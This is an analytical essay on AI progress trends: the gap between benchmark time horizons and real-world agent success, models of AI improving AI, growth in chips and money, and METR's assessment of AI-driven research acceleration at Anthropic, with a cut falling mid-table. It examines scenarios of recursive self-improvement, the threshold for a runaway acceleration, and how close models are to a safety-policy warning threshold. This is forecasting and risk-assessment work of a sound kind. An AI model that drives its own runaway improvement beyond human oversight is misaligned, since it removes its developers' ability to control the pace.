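AI agents do much worse at real work than METR's tests would suggest. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026, agents working there without help finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A month later, METR's longest measured time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, was 27 hours. OpenAI's figure had doubled from 23% in March, so real-world ability seems to be growing about as fast as ability on tests, or somewhat slower, but from a much lower level. The figures don't go back far enough to show whether that growth is speeding up.

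### The choice of unit

In August 2026 Elon Musk posted a chart of blue bars that rose steeply from 2023 to 2026, with the comment that AI is "a supersonic tsunami". Novak (2026) pointed out in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means* that the chart had no vertical axis, so the bars could have stood for spending, data centres or test scores. A label would have shown what the bars measured, but the same progress can produce different curves in different units.

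The best ECI score has risen almost linearly since early 2024, by about 16.6 points a year. Time horizons doubled about every 89 days in 2024 and 2025, or about four times a year, so each doubling corresponded to a gain of about four ECI points. If that relation held and ECI began to grow exponentially, time horizons would grow double exponentially. Whether the same models showed exponential or double exponential growth would then depend on which measure was used.

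Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither unit is right. To say how much progress has sped up, we need a scale on which every step is the same amount of capability, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. To say that capability has doubled, we also need a true zero. Lewis thinks AI has no such scale. The equal steps in ECI come from Epoch AI's assumption that a logistic curve links ability to test scores, and curves of other shapes can fit the scores just as well. If we let each benchmark have its own curve shape, the results show only which models are better, not by how much.

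Hours have a true zero, but treating them as units of capability leads to odd conclusions. METR estimated time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released three months later. Lewis notes that if capability were proportional to hours, that one step would be a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined.

The usual reply is that human working time, like money, is a meaningful measure even if "capability" isn't. An eight-hour task takes twice as much paid labour as a four-hour one, whatever intelligence turns out to be. Nguyen and Fithian criticise how METR converts time into difficulty, but they still credit the time horizon with expressing AI ability in interpretable units.

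The length of tasks AI can do, measured in hours, may not follow the same curve as the value of that work in dollars. Suppose a company spends equal amounts on tasks that take one to two hours, two to four hours, four to eight hours and so on. Each doubling of the time horizon then adds the same amount of work that AI can do, so exponential growth in hours is only linear growth in value. If the company instead spends most of its money on projects that take months, value will grow slowly at first and then quickly. A double exponential in hours could therefore be an exponential in dollars or some other curve, depending on how spending is divided among tasks of different lengths.

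Some findings don't depend on the choice of unit, such as the order of the models and the date on which a model first does a particular job. Smoothly stretching the axis can bend a straight line or straighten a curve, but it can't remove a sharp corner or change the ratio of the slopes just before and after it. The trend break of 2024 is therefore a more robust finding than a gradual upward curve, which is all that distinguishes a double exponential from an exponential.

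Lewis also argues that the agreement between ECI and time horizons may be weaker confirmation than it looks. Researchers build benchmarks to separate the best models of the day, so the tests change along with the models. A shared quirk in the tests could have produced the same abrupt change in slope in both measures.

### What METR's tests leave out

METR acknowledges that its tests differ from ordinary jobs. The people it times are skilled but new to each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that real workplace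 tasks are connected to one another and often unclear.

These differences lower performance. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In August 2025, METR reported that AI-written code often scored well but wasn't ready to use because of problems with test coverage, formatting and general quality. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would reject roughly half of AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

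A discount like this lowers a curve but doesn't necessarily change its growth rate. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing fixes, the number of acceptable fixes would grow at the same percentage rate as the number of passing ones. The two rates would differ only if the rejected share changed over time.

METR's follow-up work on other domains found that time horizons differed greatly between domains but followed similar exponential trends. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single figure such as 27 hours can't describe AI's ability at work in general.

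### Tests of judgment

The November study by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks closer to the difficult parts of a researcher's job. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. These tasks are a useful check on the main trend because AI companies can't easily train for them with reinforcement learning.

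Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. By contrast, on METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

Models have improved at designing evaluations, though. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models of a year ago as "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than real usefulness to METR, since none of the designs were really useful to it.

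One rating below a threshold and one above it show the direction of progress but not its speed, so they can't give a doubling time, let alone show that it is shrinking. Matt Putz, one of the study's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. METR's curves describe work that a program can check, and how far they apply to work that requires judgment is mostly unknown.

### Inside OpenAI and Google

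In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with data on how AI agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. He found that benchmarks imply a time horizon at 80% success 33 times as long as the one OpenAI's agents achieve on its researchers' own tasks. For Google, the ratio was 41.

The benchmark side of this comparison is an estimate that Naam made by converting each model's ECI score into the time horizon METR would be expected to find. The other side comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

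Naam also compares the companies' figures with that of the best model available from anyone on September 1, whose 80% horizon he estimates at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The figure of 26.7 hours looks too high for an 80% horizon, since METR's best result in November was 27 hours at 50% success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, and the same proportion would now give about seven hours. The smaller ratio seems more plausible, because 33 times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, which is close to that estimate. Both sides of that comparison also refer to the same models.

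The November figures from OpenAI that Naam draws on use a strict measure of success, counting only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. For its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Between January and July, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

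An agent that needs one correction during an afternoon's work therefore counts as a failure, though it may have saved its user several hours. In the same September report, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both horizons can be accurate, because the 12-minute horizon is for reliable work without help and the horizon of a few days is for work under human direction.

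Naam discusses three objections from critics: ECI may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible. A lead by Anthropic can't explain the 33-fold gap, because that gap involves only OpenAI's models. Such a lead could mean that agents at Anthropic do better at real work, but Naam says the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

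Impossible tasks could explain much of the difference between METR's results and those at OpenAI. METR checks that its tasks can be completed, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something the agent has no permission to change. If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, applying METR's formula to the remaining tasks would roughly double the 80% horizon.

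METR's use of newcomers could explain more of the gap. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, and a newcomer would take three times as long, each OpenAI task would be three times as long on METR's scale. With both adjustments, the gap would shrink from 33-fold to between five- and sixfold. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that differences in measurement could explain much of the gap, though a substantial part would probably remain.

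Agents' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. The odds of success were about 11 times higher for the monitoring tasks.

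### A lower level or slower growth?

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At METR's pace of 3.6 months per doubling, ability in real work would be about 18 months behind ability on the benchmarks. If both grow at the same rate, the delay stays the same, even though the gap in hours keeps widening. If ability in real work grows more slowly, the delay gets longer and the benchmark curves become less informative about real work.

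Naam argues that growth is slower. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But the evidence from OpenAI's success rates is more mixed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

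The table converts these percentages into odds. It also gives the time horizons from fitting METR's formula to the two ranges, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Measure at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success, 2–4 hour tasks | 0.30 | 0.85 | 4.6 months |
| Odds of success, 4–8 hour tasks | 0.15 | 0.54 | 3.8 months |
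| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, and it hardly grew, which agrees with his argument. But the 50% horizon doubled every five months, and the odds of success doubled about every four months. These doubling times are only somewhat longer than METR's 3.6 months.

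The two horizons disagree because success rates improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. This flattens the fitted curve and holds down the 80% horizon, as METR had warned could happen.

The 80% horizon in the table is also extrapolated to tasks about a tenth as long as those used to fit the curve. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have barely changed. Since a worse result on long tasks would have lengthened the 80% horizon, this fit is a poor guide to how fast reliability is improving. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence. If agents still need help with one in five of those tasks, Naam is right that reliability is lagging.

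The success rates could overstate or understate the agents' improvement. As The Rundown AI points out, the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may simply have learned what to delegate. But OpenAI's September report says researchers were handing over more high-level work. If tasks of a given length became vaguer or harder, the agents improved by more than the percentages show.

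On balance, the evidence suggests that AI ability in real work is lower than the curves indicate but is growing at a similar or somewhat slower rate, at least for research tasks with a clear outcome. METR found the same pattern in other domains, and the 50% horizon at OpenAI grew almost as fast as the benchmark one. For work that depends on judgment, the evidence shows that AI has improved but not how fast.

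None of this shows whether growth in real-world ability is accelerating, because two dates give only one growth rate. If OpenAI's odds of success keep growing at their March-to-October pace, agents will complete about 71% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 66% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in May 2027. Clearly higher success rates on a comparable mix of tasks would be evidence that progress in real work is accelerating too.

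## Could AI that improves AI produce double-exponential growth?

AI that improves AI could produce double-exponential growth, but only under special conditions. In the usual model of AI doing its own research, growth slows down, stays exponential or reaches infinity at a finite date, depending on how quickly further progress gets harder. A double exponential needs something more, such as a second input that grows on its own or a minimum time for each round of improvement. The feedback also currently looks too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. By the most favourable estimate, it has a little over half the strength needed.

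### The basic model

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be all the research done so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles when R doubles, so

S = R^r

If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, research accumulates in proportion to S. With k as a constant, this gives

dR/dt = kS = kR^r

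The growth rate of R is therefore kR^(r−1), and the growth rate of S is r times that. It falls as research accumulates if r is below 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and rises if r is above 1. Starting from R = 1, the solutions are:

- r below 1: S = (1 + (1 − r)kt)^(r/(1−r)), which is only a power of time
- r equal to 1: S = e^(kt), an ordinary exponential
- r above 1: S = (1 − (r − 1)kt)^(−r/(r−1)), which reaches infinity when t = 1/((r − 1)k)

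To double S, AI has to multiply the total research done so far by 2^(1/r), but it has twice the research capacity it had one doubling ago. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 512 years | Linear |
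| 0.8 | 19% longer | 4.8 years | Fourth power of time |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | Exponential |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.2 months | Infinite after 9.2 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 16 days | Infinite after 3.4 years |

None of these is a double exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, so growth is hyperbolic. "AI improves AI" therefore supports a double exponential only with a further assumption.

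### Two ways to get a double exponential

One addition is an input that grows whether or not AI improves. Suppose this input is the number of chips available for research, N, which grows exponentially, and that dR/dt = kNS. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate of S is kN. Because this rate rises exponentially, S grows as a double exponential. Kurzweil's equations have this form, with money in place of chips.

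But growth is double exponential only if r is exactly 1. If r is above 1, S still reaches infinity at a finite date, only sooner. If r is below 1, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into an ordinary exponential, at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of N. With r at 0.8, software efficiency ends up growing four times as fast as N. With r at 0.95, the multiple is 19, so growth could look double exponential for some time before it settled.

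The other addition is a minimum length for each round of improvement. The equations above assume that AI benefits from every discovery immediately, but a company has to build and train a new model first. Ord points out that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date if the time needed for each round, which he calls the generation time, has a floor. Only finitely many rounds can then happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

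Feedback strong enough for hyperbolic growth then produces a double exponential instead. For example, a system that adds the square of its current level in every round grows from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and the number of digits roughly doubles each time. In the model above, if r were 1.2 and a new generation of AI took six months, the growth rate would eventually rise by about 20% per generation and double about every two years.

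Ord considers this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, the default outcome when feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress and generation times can't approach zero. It doesn't have to be a double exponential. He also finds it quite plausible that each round would multiply ability by the same factor while automation shortened the rounds to some minimum length. Growth would then change from a slow exponential to a fast one and finally level off. During the change from slow to fast, the curve would bend upward on a log plot, like a double exponential, but only until the rounds stopped getting shorter.

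### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency triples in a year while cumulative research doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. If cumulative research also triples, r is 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025) made this comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They took rates of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured research effort by the number of human researchers. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. In that case, AI that fully automated its own development might produce dramatically more capable systems within months, without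 more chips.

Counting only people leaves out the computing power they use. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count researchers, the chips that run experiments and the chips that run AI assistants. In principle, they weight each by its share of spending. They can't do this exactly because AI companies don't publish the shares, but researchers and experimental chips have both grown about threefold a year. Software efficiency has also roughly tripled each year, so they estimate r at about 1, which is the threshold.

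Small errors matter a great deal there, and estimates of software progress differ by much more. For each estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the table shows its logarithm divided by the logarithm of 3, which represents threefold yearly growth in effort.

| Estimate of software progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
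| Pretraining, leading models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, the highest estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

These values cover every case from growth that fades rapidly to growth that reaches infinity early. They are also averages over a period when people did nearly all the research, and r could fall as the easier discoveries run out. Eth and Davidson may be right that r is above 1, but the data don't support much confidence either way.

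### What could weaken the feedback

AI systems that do research would still have to test their ideas by training models, and the number of available chips limits how many tests they can run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed.

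How much this matters depends on how easily extra research labour can replace extra compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model implies that labour can readily replace compute, but the other, which accounts for the growing size of leading AI models, implies that it can't. Data on four companies over eleven years are too limited to show which version is right.

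Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments. This is a good answer if small experiments remain informative, but not if researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, because the experiments then grow along with the models.

Training a new generation also takes time, often months. Eth and Davidson again expect efficiency gains to shorten it progressively. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If he is right, growth can't be hyperbolic, but it could still be double exponential.

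A less familiar objection is that AI may be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose that two necessary steps each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other step still uses as much computing power as before. Some steps also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's potential, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", which could easily be mistaken for a double exponential while they lasted.

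Some algorithms help only in very large models. If much of past progress came from such algorithms, software gains would run out without more chips. But researchers may have found so many of them because companies kept building larger models, and might have found others if chips had been scarce.

None of these objections is decisive. In a July note on the paper (METR, 2026), two of its authors say that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

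### How strong is the feedback now?

The r model describes a future in which AI does all the research. AI now does only part of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate the strength of the feedback at this stage. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. If r is 1, about 15% more research can provide that increase through better algorithms. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each additional ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

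When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was not clear that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% per point, and the feedback would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong.

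Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more pessimistic. He calculates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". His chart of the loop's strength cites the same model. With the model's other numbers unchanged, his range implies that AI made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. That is low but not unreasonable, given how poorly people estimate their own productivity.

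Naam doesn't deny that AI already helps to improve AI, or that it may one day do so without human help. His central argument is that full automation wouldn't remove diminishing returns. Each improvement makes AI a better researcher, but it also uses up an easier discovery, so the next one takes more work. Progress has continued so far because companies kept multiplying their spending on chips and staff. So better AI might be needed just to maintain the current pace.

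He also argues that companies can't avoid this by running huge numbers of AI researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), he reviews evidence that additional agents working in parallel mostly add speed. On harder problems, the benefit of each extra agent often shrinks very quickly and may disappear. If agents mostly duplicate each other's work, running a hundred times as many could increase R by much less than a factor of a hundred.

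Another calculation from Cunningham and colleagues' figures supports him. Older data suggest that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers of the previous quality. The gain in total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. For one ECI point to add 15% to its research effort, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI if the 30% figure is right, and all of it if the 15% figure is right. But better algorithms can also make AI cheaper to run, so the same chips can support more AI researchers. The calculation leaves out this effect, which drives the r model.

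The weakest part of Naam's case is that it measures only past feedback. Nine per cent is an average over 16 points, and AI's usefulness for research has probably risen unevenly. If productivity rose from two to four times its old level over the last four of those points, the recent gain was about 19% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

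Naam's further claim that there is no sign of acceleration is too strong for the past few years, since ECI and time horizons both began growing faster around 2024. But he is right that neither has clearly sped up again since. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

Others have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects at least a year of rapid progress as AI makes engineering easier, but no runaway process. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of progress has become more expensive. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

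On the other side, Smith cites the measured speed-up at Anthropic and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research with mathematics. AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years, and Patel thinks AI research is similar because researchers can check the results and let AI practise thousands of times. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas checking a new training method means training a model, which is again limited by chips and time.

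Recent growth alone can't settle the disagreement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, that determines whether each improvement leads to larger or smaller ones. Progress can be rapid while that number is below the threshold for self-amplification, and the number can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

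### Are the inputs accelerating?

Chips, money and staff could be the separate, exponentially growing input that a double exponential requires. They may also explain current progress without any feedback from AI. The table combines the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected with the chip spending figures given earlier.

| Input | Growth | Is growth itself speeding up? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading models | 4- to 5-fold a year | No, about the same since 2010 |
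| Total capacity of the world's AI chips | 3.3-fold a year | No clear evidence |
| Spending on AI chips | About 2.7-fold a year, 2023–2025 | No clear evidence |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold a year | No clear evidence |
| AI companies' revenue | About 3-fold a year | At some companies, perhaps |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3-fold a year | Estimates differ too much to tell |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI coding tools | 100-fold in six months | Yes, from a tiny base |

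The last figure, which OpenAI published in July 2026, is the only clear acceleration. It can't keep growing at that pace for long, because it is a share and can't exceed 100%.

Steady exponential growth in the other inputs is enough to explain the recent pace. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. At 15% per point, that adds about 17 ECI points a year, almost exactly the pace since 2024. The match may be partly coincidence, because the inputs grew about as fast before 2024, when the index rose only about 9 points a year.

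Growth in several inputs may slow before 2030. Training compute has grown faster than the world's stock of chips, so the largest training runs use a rising share of that stock, which can't continue indefinitely. At current rates, the share would grow about 3.5-fold in four years. Staff growth is also hard to sustain. A company with 5,000 employees that kept growing 2.5-fold a year would have almost 200,000 after four years.

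Money may be the tightest limit. If the chip capacity a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, spending has to grow about 2.2-fold a year to keep total capacity growing 3.3-fold. At that rate, every $100 billion spent on chips in 2026 would have to become about $2.4 trillion in 2030. Revenue is growing quickly enough to help, but outside investors still pay for much of the companies' spending, so growth also depends on investors' confidence.

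Electricity supply and local opposition add to the difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion.

If growth in training compute fell from 4.5-fold to twofold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow almost sevenfold a year, instead of threefold, to keep ECI rising at its present pace. AI could therefore speed up research a great deal without making capabilities improve faster than they do now, as Naam suggests.

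AI could also help increase the inputs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots manufacture more of them. These loops could relieve the chip shortage, but factories take longer to build than software, so these loops are less likely to prevent a slowdown before 2030.

### Did companies buy recent progress with higher running costs?

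Companies can also improve results by paying for a model to work longer on each task. Some critics think this explains much of the recent acceleration. Like spending on reinforcement learning, this spending could multiply quickly only while it was small.

The effect on the trend could be abrupt. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and AI costs $1 for each hour of human work it replaces, but the AI's hourly cost doubles every 3.6 months. After two years, AI would cost as much as the person, and longer time horizons would have little commercial value.

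Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A simple test suggested in discussion of the paper is to compare how fast the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles with how fast time horizons double. If cost doubles more slowly, an hour of AI work is getting cheaper even as the tasks get longer. If it doubles faster, the trend comes partly from companies spending more per hour of AI work.

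Higher spending can't explain all of the improvement, because extra spending eventually stops helping older models. In METR's tests, GPT-4o made little further progress beyond tasks of roughly ten minutes, however much text it generated. GPT-5 reached tasks of more than two hours, which GPT-4o could not have matched on any realistic budget.

The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly after a model first reaches it, perhaps tenfold a year. If an AI system can do a month-long project in 2027 but costs ten times as much as a person, it may cost about the same as a person by 2028. High running costs would then delay the economic effects of a new ability by about a year. They would slow the capability trend only if each new record required a larger increase in spending than companies could afford.

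## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, and judged that AI was the main reason. This is the best evidence yet that AI is helping to improve AI at a noticeable rate. But the estimate covers only one doubling of the rate of improvement at one company, most of the supporting data are secret, and it doesn't show that the rate will keep doubling.

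### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on it from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

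Some of the scores were for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't try these models itself. But METR learned when each one became available to most employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models.

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which makes the old one about 15.

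That interval covers only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

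METR is more confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. AI still couldn't make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could happen soon.

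The public can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers speed up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may be stronger, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about some of it.

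There is some reason to trust METR here. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also criticised the redactions, while acknowledging that it could lose future access by doing so.

The measurement covers only well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Anthropic's best models are close to the top of many of the benchmarks. As with time horizons, progress on vaguer work could be slower.

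### What Anthropic had said earlier in 2026

Anthropic's statements became less reassuring over the year. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but considered the survey weak evidence, because it had few respondents and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked an intermediate case, in which AI greatly speeds up research long before it can do all of it.

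Anthropic then reported that its Mythos model made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make Mythos worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, without tiring and without AI. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

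Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated the implied gain in research productivity under several standard economic models, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In all of them, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the one about code quality is easy to doubt because AI models can produce long code cheaply.

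In August, Anthropic published a second risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it said that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's products. The report also said that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version that METR read put the speed-up closer to twofold, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private report's leading indicators.

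"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a much lower number. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

Anthropic continued to rate the risk from automated research as "low" in that report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company was less confident in this rating than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

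Mowshowitz reports further estimates from the documents released with new models in the autumn. The document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. METR's later figure of 1.9 does not show that the pace is still rising, because the increase from 1.7 came from adding unreleased models to the chart, which gave a better estimate of the same slope.

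### From twice the progress to ten times the researcher

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more, perhaps tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

First, algorithms have started improving faster, but training compute, the other part of effective compute, has not sped up, so AI has to speed up algorithmic progress enough to make up for it. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. For the total to double to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Cotra thinks algorithmic progress needs to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she widens this to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of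 the credit are both uncertain.

Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which labour (L) and experimental compute (K) matter equally:

research output = L^0.5 × K^0.5

If K stays on its old path, doubling output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

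The third step accounts for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI's help must keep increasing just to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months of this, the company's researchers would need to be doing ten days' work each day. Giving each of them a team of ten would help much less, because people in a team have to coordinate and can't do every step at once.

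The first step is sound if METR is right about training compute, but the result depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. The table shows her first two steps applied to four of METR's ratios. The calculations attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI and assume that training compute and algorithms previously contributed equally.

| METR's ratio | Part due to AI | Algorithmic progress | Speed-up of researchers |
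|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
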